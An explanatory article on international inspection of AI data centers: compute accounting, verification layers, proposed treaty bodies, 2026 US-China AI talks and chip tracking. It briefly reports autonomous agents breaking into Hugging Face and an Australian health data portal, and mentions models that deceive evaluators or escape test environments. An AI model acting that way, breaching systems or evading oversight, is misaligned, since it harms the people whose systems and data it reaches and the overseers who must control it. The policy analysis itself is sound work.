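# International inspection of AI data centers: how rival states could arrange it, and what privacy-preserving audits cost

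## What would be inspected, and why rivals might agree to it

International inspection of AI data centers is a proposed form of arms control. Governments would promise to announce, limit or test the largest AI systems built on their territory, and an outside body would inspect the buildings where developers train and run those systems. No such arrangement exists, but researchers have been designing one for several years, modeled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The United States and China opened a new series of talks on AI risks in September 2026, though the published agreements contain nothing about inspection.

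Verification is the usual term for how one party gets evidence that another is keeping an agreement. The inspected state is the party whose sites are checked, and the inspecting side is the party or body that checks them. Between rivals, each government would be both, so the United States would have to grant China the same access in Texas that it demands in Guizhou.

### Chips, training and inference

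An AI data center is a large building full of racks of servers. A typical server holds eight AI chips (processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models), along with ordinary processors, memory and storage. Short, very fast links connect the chips inside a server, and a second network of cables and switches connects the servers, so that thousands of chips can work on a single problem. Power supply and cooling take up most of the remaining space. One Nvidia H100, a common reference chip, draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts, not counting cooling.

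A workload is the job that a group of chips is running. The two kinds that matter here are training and inference. In training, the developer feeds a model large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The chips have to share the adjustments they compute, so they exchange data constantly and stay synchronized for weeks or months. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the model answers users. A small group of chips can handle a request alone, and the load rises and falls with demand.

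Training and inference used to be easier to tell apart. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempted answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Most of the computation in such a run goes to generating text, which looks a lot like inference from outside. The same chips also do both jobs, so inspectors can't tell which one is under way by walking through the building.

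Inspectors would still start with the chips, because chips are easier to track than a model's weights. The weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so an inspector who searches a site and finds no forbidden file learns almost nothing. Chips come from a small number of factories and can't be copied like a file. They draw power, give off heat and can carry serial numbers, and a developer of large models needs thousands of them at once.

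Counting chips gives an upper limit on what a state can do with them. To turn the count into an amount of work, the literature uses compute, the number of single arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the chips perform:

compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × time

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Large training runs often achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, since chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. That is about three times the 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

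Under the same formula and assumptions, a cheat with 1,000 hidden chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and one with 100 would need almost eight years. This is why most proposals ignore small collections of chips.

A state could lie about any of these terms. For example, it could declare its chips and dates truthfully but hide half of the compute by claiming that the chips ran at 20 percent of peak when they ran at 40. An agreement also has to specify how it counts operations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, because an H100 works roughly twice as fast on the former.

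### What governments might promise

The least demanding commitment would be for each state to notify the others before anyone on its territory starts a training run above some threshold. Inspectors could verify this without seeing the model, but they would need a reliable list of large clusters and enough monitoring to detect a large unannounced run. In practice, that means distinguishing training from inference at every large site. Rivals would still learn when the next major model is coming and roughly how big it is.

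A cap on the size of training runs would require more inspection, because inspectors would have to measure how much compute went into a particular model. A developer could obscure that total, for example by stopping a run just under the limit, moving the weights to another site and continuing under a different project name. Inspectors would therefore have to link workloads across sites and months, and be confident that no part of the run took place on chips they didn't know about.

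Rules on safety or use require the deepest inspection of what the computers run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper largely from the US research organization RAND, give the example of a rule that developers must test future frontier models for how far they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing them widely. An inspector needs evidence about the model itself and evidence that the model that passed the test is the one now answering users. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the work is the same whichever rule the parties choose: inspectors must establish which models, data and code the chips actually ran, then run the agreed tests on them.

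For all three kinds of promise, they caution that proving a model took fewer than a given number of operations, or scored below a given mark on a test, does not prove that it is safe. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a cap that constrains them this year may constrain them very little in five years.

### From declaration to verdict

Each state would first submit a declaration, a formal statement of its chips, sites and large workloads. The inspecting side, either a new international agency or a team from the rival government, would then search for anything left out of the declaration. It could use national technical means, which are a state's own tools for monitoring another remotely, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Next, inspectors would visit sites and compare the declaration with the hardware installed there.

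A correct count on the day of a visit is little evidence of what happens the following month, so devices would have to keep monitoring the site after the inspectors leave. The inspecting side would also need to check that the state has described its computing work accurately, for example by re-running a sample. Finally, someone has to decide whether a discrepancy comes from a broken meter, a clerical mistake or a violation.

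The later steps depend on the earlier ones. Even a perfect re-run of a declared workload gives little assurance if there is a second, undeclared cluster elsewhere. Baker and colleagues similarly divide the problem into two parts. The first is to show that declared uses of large-scale compute (thousands of AI chips over multiple months) comply, meaning that models and outputs were produced as claimed and have the required properties. The second is to show that there are no undeclared large-scale uses, at either known or hidden data centers.

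To cover both halves they propose six "layers" of verification.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems, including suppliers that one side distrusts; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
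| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total compute, while trusted computers re-run declared work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate clusters that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through narrow, non-public channels | Depends on how many people are in on the violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews of personnel | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
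| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

Baker and colleagues claim that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and that the six are largely independent. Much of the benefit of combining the layers depends on the second claim. If six fully independent layers each caught a violation only half the time, a cheat would get past all of them once in 64 attempts. The cheat's odds are much better if a single weakness defeats several layers, and some of these layers plainly share one. A small, loyal and frightened staff weakens both the whistleblower program and the interviews. Engineers have also yet to build or stress-test many parts of the three hardware layers. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably circumvent those layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas the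 personnel layers could start with little preparation.

A second scheme appears in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. The paper discusses how to turn broad aims for AI governance into claims that someone could check, and three approaches to checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the labels, confidence comes from people and institutions in the first, mathematics in the second, and the machines and the sites that house them in the third. Shih and colleagues treat the three as complementary, but note that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. Perhaps more significant is that researchers from both countries wrote the paper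 together.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most optimistic of the major studies. The researchers examined several possible agreements, making pessimistic assumptions about technical and political conditions so that their conclusions would hold even if either turned out badly. They found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. For rules on AI development and deployment in data centers, they think verification is possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One scheme they describe combines narrow-purpose verification hardware inside ordinary data centers with a separate data center that both sides have checked and trust to run privacy-preserving computations.

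Harack and colleagues also say that detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices in sensitive fields, especially weapons, face severe political obstacles. Unlike a data center, a drone moves around and can do a wide range of things, and no army wants a rival's inspector reading its drones' software.

### Why a rival might say yes

Some dangers from advanced AI would cross borders, including easier access to weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI systems. A state that held back alone would bear the disadvantages of restraint while its rival raced ahead and created the danger anyway. Baker and colleagues argue that states may accept limits only if they can see that others are keeping them, which is an old argument from arms control. They point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that produced quick and deep cooperation, in the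 first case between enemies.

The incidents of 2026 are milder than those, but they make the argument more concrete. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Such an agent could also breach a Chinese portal.

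Rivals might also agree to inspection for commercial reasons. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to over a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with the military ones that worry it. Baker and colleagues suggest that if Washington could verify how foreign buyers used the chips, it could replace some blanket bans with narrower rules and let American companies sell more. A buyer state might accept inspection of its data centers in exchange for the chips. It is uncertain how attractive Beijing would find this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November of a "paucity of orders" from China even for the Nvidia H200, which it may buy under license, as Chinese firms try to build their own supply (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

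A government has to weigh these gains against the risk of exposing trade secrets, perhaps military secrets, and how its best laboratories work. The main question for any design is how far technology can reduce that exposure.

### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, each government published its own account of the next steps. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both. Washington called the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and Beijing called it the AI Dialogue. Both accounts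 described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another meeting in or before November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither quoted passage provides for verification.

Unlike an inspection, an incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report, when it chooses to report it. Even to set that up, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other, as technology policy analyst Paul Triolo pointed out in an interview with VOA.

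The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on 10 November that he expected the two sides to next exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri similarly argued that the dialogue should turn to the steps developers must take before they release a system. Sharing testing practices would be a first step toward a safety rule that someone might one day verify, though it would not commit anyone to using those practices.

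President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, says Xi urged coordination on AI safety risks and continued human control of AI, but it does not mention military use. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The only substantive promise from the year's diplomacy is therefore close to the area that Harack and colleagues judged hardest to verify.

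UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said both sides had confirmed the dialogue's November session for the 27th. Whether they met that day remains unconfirmed, and no result is known. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The dispute over feasibility

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, has claimed that the United States could not verify China's compliance with an AI agreement. If he is right, a treaty would constrain only a side that intended to comply. Much of the administration's conduct fits that suspicion. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent, and Bessent called Chinese models dangerous. Trump's own statements are mixed. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him saying that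 he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", while VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Others avoid the question by asking for less. A proposal from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is for a modest technical dialogue that works without inspectors. Two Brookings fellows described to VOA what an incident channel might handle. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system knocking a hospital offline in an unintended cyberattack. Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behavior in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought anything involving nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the two sides could agree on much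 more than the September results, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could build some confidence.

The modest course, a hotline for warning a rival about a runaway agent, serves both sides even when neither trusts the other. But it cannot support a cap on training. A government that believes its rival is a few months behind will not stop training just because the two have a hotline.

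Those who want to prepare for verification now accept part of what Sacks says. Baker and colleagues write that a determined state could probably defeat today's hardware methods, and that verifying a cap signed this winter would depend mainly on intelligence agencies and on people willing to talk. But Sacks treats the problem as a permanent fact about China, while they see it as a temporary limitation of the equipment. Harack and colleagues argue that research and policy steps taken now would reduce both the cost and the security worries of a later agreement. According to Baker and colleagues, whether governments in a crisis find "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies" would depend partly on pilot programs, funding and deliberate attempts to break the designs.

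This seems the stronger position. Although Sacks's objection is a good reason to refuse a strict cap today, it is a weak argument against building the tools, which would take years that a crisis may not allow. But "possible within a few years" is a forecast about devices that mostly do not exist, and it assumes a serious effort that neither government has announced. Preparation also has risks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever controls the monitoring.

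## Who would run the inspections

Governments can staff an inspection in three ways. They can send their own officials into each other's sites, create a new agency under the agreement, or give the work to an existing agency. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, sorts past arms control treaties into these three types. The choice determines whose staff see a rival's laboratories and whose judgment counts when the two sides disagree about the findings.

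The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. For thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked every truck that left for banned SS-20 missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government chose its own inspectors, so the two never had to agree on a neutral party. The drawbacks are that a rival's officials carry out the inspections and that each side then announces its own verdict.

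The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, relies on an agency that already existed, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA was founded in 1957 and now carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead created a new agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has about 100 inspectors. An existing agency would start AI inspections with offices, legal privileges and a payroll already in place. But the IAEA hired its inspectors to account for uranium and plutonium, and it would need different people to read training code.

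### What the treaty record shows

Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted how often treaties used each kind of inspector. They used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors, who work for a new or existing organization, 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for bilateral treaties.

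Two governments can arrange to inspect each other, but a large group of states can't easily coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections. A neutral secretariat solves that problem, and a government accused of cheating will find it harder to dismiss the secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

In the same data, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national ones did. The IAEA leaves cameras and seals at nuclear sites. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of 337 facilities that monitor for signs of nuclear explosions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as a precedent for monitoring compute continuously and keeping on-site visits as a backup.

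The numbers behind these percentages are fairly small. If every mechanism in the database belongs to either a bilateral or a multilateral treaty, the 99 mechanisms must split into 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral to produce the published figures. Institutional inspectors would then account for three of the bilateral mechanisms and 18 of the multilateral ones. The average treaty in the set has three mechanisms, so many of those 18 probably come from the same few agreements.

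A count of treaties also leaves out failed negotiations. In 1963, as Mark Daley recounts in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The two countries had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year omitted underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection. A database of agreed mechanisms can't show how often the choice of inspectors or the number of visits prevented an agreement, and these percentages don't show which inspectors caught cheats.

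How much a treaty relies on remote monitoring may depend more on what it covers than on who employs the inspectors. An underground explosion can be detected thousands of miles away, and a sealed container of plutonium stays in one place, so both could be monitored remotely even if the inspectors worked for the US government.

Bilateral treaties have almost always used national inspectors, so precedent weighs against creating a new agency for an agreement between the United States and China alone. Even in multilateral treaties, institutional inspectors account for slightly less than half of the mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs a purpose-built inspectorate, but they base this more on an argument about coordination than on how often past treaties used institutional inspectors. That argument, though good for a treaty with a hundred members,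 is weak for a treaty with two.

They also found that treaties that set up an agency have seldom protected states' own remote monitoring, such as by satellite. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with this monitoring, known as national technical means, are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven that prohibit concealment. A multilateral AI treaty with such protection would therefore be new. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend one because they expect states to do some compute monitoring themselves.

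### Four designs

The most detailed institutional plan comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states. An Executive Council would set policy, and a Coalition Technical Body would track chips and coordinate monitoring.

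Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a hybrid of the chemical-weapons body (OPCW) and the test-ban body (CTBTO). It would be structured like the OPCW, particularly in how it works with industry, and would rely on a monitoring network as the CTBTO does. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, and any telemetry that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the network detected an anomaly or a member state asked for a visit.

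Daley's narrower plan would require the United States and China each to declare any training run above a threshold and let the other monitor it. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. Daley offers the plan as a case for thinking through the problems of verification and cautions against treating it as a blueprint.

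The loosest proposal came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, and that it could resemble the IAEA (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). He suggested starting with existing institutions, by linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other countries are creating.

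| | US-China coalition (MIRI) | Chemical-weapons and test-ban hybrid (Uppsala) | Joint secretariat (Daley) | IAEA-style body (Lehane) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US and China on the Council; other states join the coalition | Many states | US and China, with help from states that host chips | US-led, including China |
| Who appoints inspectors | US and China send their own; the Council appoints the head of the technical body | The new agency, by implication | The two governments, by implication | Not specified |
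| Who receives raw data | Technical staff, under supervision; US and China also receive information on declared runs | The agency, through its monitoring network | The secretariat, limited to agreed records | Not specified |
| How it decides | Consensus, with a veto for each Council member | No voting rule; some anomalies trigger inspections automatically | Jointly | Not specified |
| Who pays | Council members | Not specified | The two governments, by implication | Not specified |
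| What members gain | Assurance about rivals; access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Shared monitoring and findings that are harder to dismiss | Warning of a rival's large training runs | Safer, more resilient AI systems |

### Votes and vetoes

The MIRI draft proposes a coalition resembling an international agency and built around the United States and China inspecting each other. Inspectors representing each country would have to be on site and approve in writing any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it could start. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. The rule covers every member, so a French laboratory would need written approval from both.

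The Council, which sits above the inspectors, can adopt a new policy only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who holds power in AI, and they argue that a small Council can change the rules faster than a large one. The Council can admit more members and can invite other states to its discussions without giving them a vote.

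Speed matters because the rules would go out of date quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 largely still work, since chemical weapons have changed little, but AI capabilities move in cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The MIRI draft therefore lets the technical body's Director-General immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research if delay would create a security risk. Such changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. If somebody found a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the Director-General could lower the compute threshold that day, but either Washington or Beijing could let the change lapse by withholding approval. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall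 them.

The vetoes could do more damage when one of the two governments is under suspicion. The Council's duties include approving challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. If the consensus rule applies to those approvals, either government could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by supporting each government's own efforts to verify compliance, so the other side would still have a way to check if a visit were blocked. But the American government would then be relying on its own intelligence agencies, as it does today.

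Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an unexplained anomaly in the compute data should start an inspection even if no government is willing to ask for one. They observe that states have not invoked formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. The idea is attractive, but somebody has to decide how large an anomaly must be to start an inspection, and they leave that for later work. A state that wanted fewer inspections could press for a less sensitive trigger, which would be much easier to defend in public than vetoing a visit.

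### Who sees the data

Under the MIRI draft, a developer seeking approval for a training run would have to submit all of its training code and data. Technical staff could examine the material only under supervision, with logs of who had access, and inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. But inspectors would also have to check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, so Chinese officials would read American training code and American officials would read Chinese code. The rules would stop them from copying files, but an experienced engineer could still remember useful ideas from the code.

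Daley's secretariat would receive only narrowly specified records of chip use. He adds that the inspected state should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told, a condition he calls filterability. He says that whether any system could meet this condition against a determined government is conjecture.

The hybrid agency's first layer of monitoring would gather information about power, chips and cloud use across many countries, without needing to read anyone's code. Together, this information would show where the world's computing capacity is, so every capable intelligence service would want it. A neutral staff would keep a rival's officials out of the server room, but the rival could still recruit someone on the staff.

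### What membership would buy

Under the MIRI draft, only the Council's members would pay for the coalition's regular budget, and they would set each member's share themselves. The initial members would be the United States and China. This funding arrangement spares smaller states the expense, but it lets either of the two deprive the technical body of funds by withholding its share.

The benefits of membership vary more. Daley's proposal would give members only warning of a rival's large training runs, which is useful if both governments expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. He concedes that a government expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to join, because the warning would help its rival catch up.

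SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a more tangible reward in July. A forum of government representatives, independent experts and others would set standards, provide analysis, and make AI technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Analysts at the Brookings Institution argued that the G7 should accept the industry's offer to help set standards only if governments could enforce them.

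A country thinking of joining for the technology would have to consider how secure its access would be. SiliconANGLE reports that in June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced the American AI company Anthropic to briefly withdraw two models. If one government can cut off the benefits on its own, other countries have less reason to rely on a US-led forum's promise to provide them.

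The US government's own interest is uncertain. Bloomberg reported that White House officials had indicated before the Beijing summit that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

### National regulators and evaluators inside laboratories

Any inspection body would depend on national authorities. Private companies own many of the relevant data centers and must follow domestic law, so an international agency would usually need a government to compel them to keep records and admit inspectors. The quality of the agency's evidence would therefore depend partly on what national regulators already collect.

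Regulators currently collect little information that they can check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act, an American executive order revoked in January 2025, and the United Kingdom's voluntary testing program. All three relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and none had an independent technical way to verify them. An international agency that only added up national reports would have the same weakness.

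Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither Washington nor Beijing has an institutional structure that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security. This would quickly become a problem for Lehane's plan to link safety institutes, because an institute can compare test methods with a foreign counterpart but can't promise access to a data center that also does work for the military.

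The main American proposal for stronger national oversight comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He has called for an independent evaluator with the same access as an employee, who could follow a model throughout its training and test whether it had crossed agreed danger thresholds, which would trigger a checkpoint. No American regulation requires such an evaluator. OpenAI has separately asked Washington to require government researchers to evaluate the most advanced models, so that some tests can take place in a classified setting. In May, the Trump administration was preparing an order that favored voluntary reviews.

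China's binding AI rules apply when a company provides a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. The company may have to complete some security assessments and filings before launch, and regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind the service. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, goes further by naming models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. It also asks developers to validate safety during training, but it is only guidance. Neither the framework nor the binding rules give an independent evaluator an ongoing role inside the laboratory.

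Chinese regulators have legal powers that their American counterparts lack, but those powers apply when a company offers a public service, which makes them awkward for verifying a limit on training. A company might train a large model and use it only internally. Zhao notes that releasing a model's weights for anyone to download may not clearly count as providing a public service either. An embedded evaluator would see both kinds of model during training.

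Beijing, however, has no particular reason to trust an evaluator chosen by an American company or regulator, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese one. Embedded evaluators would be most useful to an international inspectorate for keeping records. They could log test results and training dates during a run, and foreign inspectors could later check a sample of the logs against the hardware. Zhao also points out that Amodei's essay paired its safety measures with blocking chip sales to China and preserving the American lead, so Beijing is likely to judge the proposal partly by its effect on Chinese companies.

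### Finding the inspectors

An AI inspectorate would have to hire from the industry it inspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at the leading developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years of service, so it loses experienced people.

A staff of 100 inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, a modest sum by the industry's standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the same money would buy roughly 1,600 of them, and large clusters contain many thousands. It may be harder to persuade member governments to let international civil servants earn several times what their own ministers do.

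Not every inspector would need to be a leading researcher. Counting chips and checking seals takes care and some technical training. Reading training code to see whether it contains a forbidden technique, as the MIRI draft requires, takes someone who could plausibly have written it. Judging what a model can do takes similar expertise. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, but the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so an inspector can't tell from the chips alone whether their use is forbidden.

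People with those skills would also attract job offers from the companies they had inspected or from competitors. An inspector who spent two years reading Chinese training code and then joined an American laboratory would bring that knowledge along, and no rule about storage devices could prevent it. A long ban on working in the industry afterward would help, but recruiting inspectors would then require higher salaries.

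### States that host the chips

Some of the data centers will be in countries that build no leading models. An American company could own a site in Malaysia, for instance, and rent its chips to a Chinese developer. Daley's test case has only two parties, but he acknowledges that a real agreement would need cooperation from the states that host chips and cloud services. If those states stayed out, a developer could move its undeclared work there. Ansari describes the same problem on a smaller scale, in which a customer turned away by one cloud provider can divide its work among several providers or countries.

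Under the MIRI draft, a host state could keep its chips if it declared its large clusters and admitted inspectors, but it would have no vote unless the Council let it join. The draft would deny non-members any AI chips or chip factories that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. The researcher Haydn Belfield has made a similar proposal, which Ansari summarizes as a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the NPT and an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA. In effect, the countries with the chips would offer access to them in return for inspection.

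A host might reasonably resent facing the political consequences of letting American and Chinese officials into its data centers while those two countries, which have the most advanced models, set the rules. A larger governing body would give hosts more reason to cooperate, but it would make decisions more slowly.

Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling chip inspections there on a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it allows IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. It is not obvious that China would accept a similar arrangement for chips, since part of its assurance about the world's chip supply would then depend on a deal between Taiwan and the United States, China's main rival.

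### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Lehane and Altman both point to the IAEA as a precedent. Some nuclear specialists, notably Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, criticize the comparison. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval Politika published in a Russian-language version, they argue that admirers of the nuclear system credit it with too much. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programs under heavy American pressure, backed by security guarantees and access to markets. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to get the bomb and succeeded.

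This history casts serious doubt on whether an inspectorate could restrain the United States or China. In the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, a superpower pressed a smaller state that depended on it, but no country has similar leverage over Washington or Beijing.

Panda and LaRoche also emphasize differences in the technology. Governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them, while private companies build most AI, under commercial pressure and faster than governments can regulate. Nuclear material is easier to track than the components of AI, and nuclear technology has far fewer uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues mainly from this difference in uses. Rebecca Gibbons, in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds one useful parallel in the danger of leaving enormously consequential decisions to one person,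 whether a president or the head of an AI company.

Model weights are hard to track, but chips are much easier, which is why most inspection designs start with hardware. AI's many uses pose a harder problem. A ban on powerful chips would destroy the legitimate industry along with the dangerous projects, so inspectors would have to allow most of what they saw.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, written with James McKeon) distinguishes the IAEA's job from arms control verification, two things that AI proposals often confuse. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear program remains civilian, chiefly by detecting the diversion of material that could be used in weapons. Arms control verification lets states check each other's compliance with an agreement, as the INF Treaty did. The IAEA did its work while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals. An AI agency modeled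 closely on it could likewise inspect a data center in Malaysia while leaving the leading American and Chinese projects uninspected.

The INF Treaty is therefore a better model than the IAEA for an agreement between rivals, at least at the start. The first inspectors would probably be American and Chinese officials, with a small joint secretariat to keep records and handle disputes, much as Daley describes. A larger agency would make sense once so many host states had joined that mutual visits became unmanageable. Panda and McKeon, who think nuclear experience is useful for verification in particular, say the main obstacles to nuclear verification were domestic and international politics.

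In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. That order would help foreign inspectors, who will have very little to check until Washington and Beijing require their own companies to keep accurate records of the compute they use. But domestic rules can't replace foreign inspection, because each government would still be vouching for its own companies.

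## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centers

Inspectors can't judge what a state's chips are doing until they know how many there are and where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the control of AI hardware into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect the third to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. A register of chips would help with the last two tasks, because inspectors wouldn't have to search for chips whose location they already know.

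### From factory to scrapyard

Inspectors would start counting chips at the factory, the stage of the supply chain with the fewest companies. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins an AI chip to its memory. Only three companies make that memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Inspectors could compare a factory's declared output with the most it could produce, which Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest estimating from its floor area or number of lithography machines in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early survey of the field. They could also check memory deliveries, since a factory that secretly packaged 50,000 chips would have to hide the memory it bought for them.

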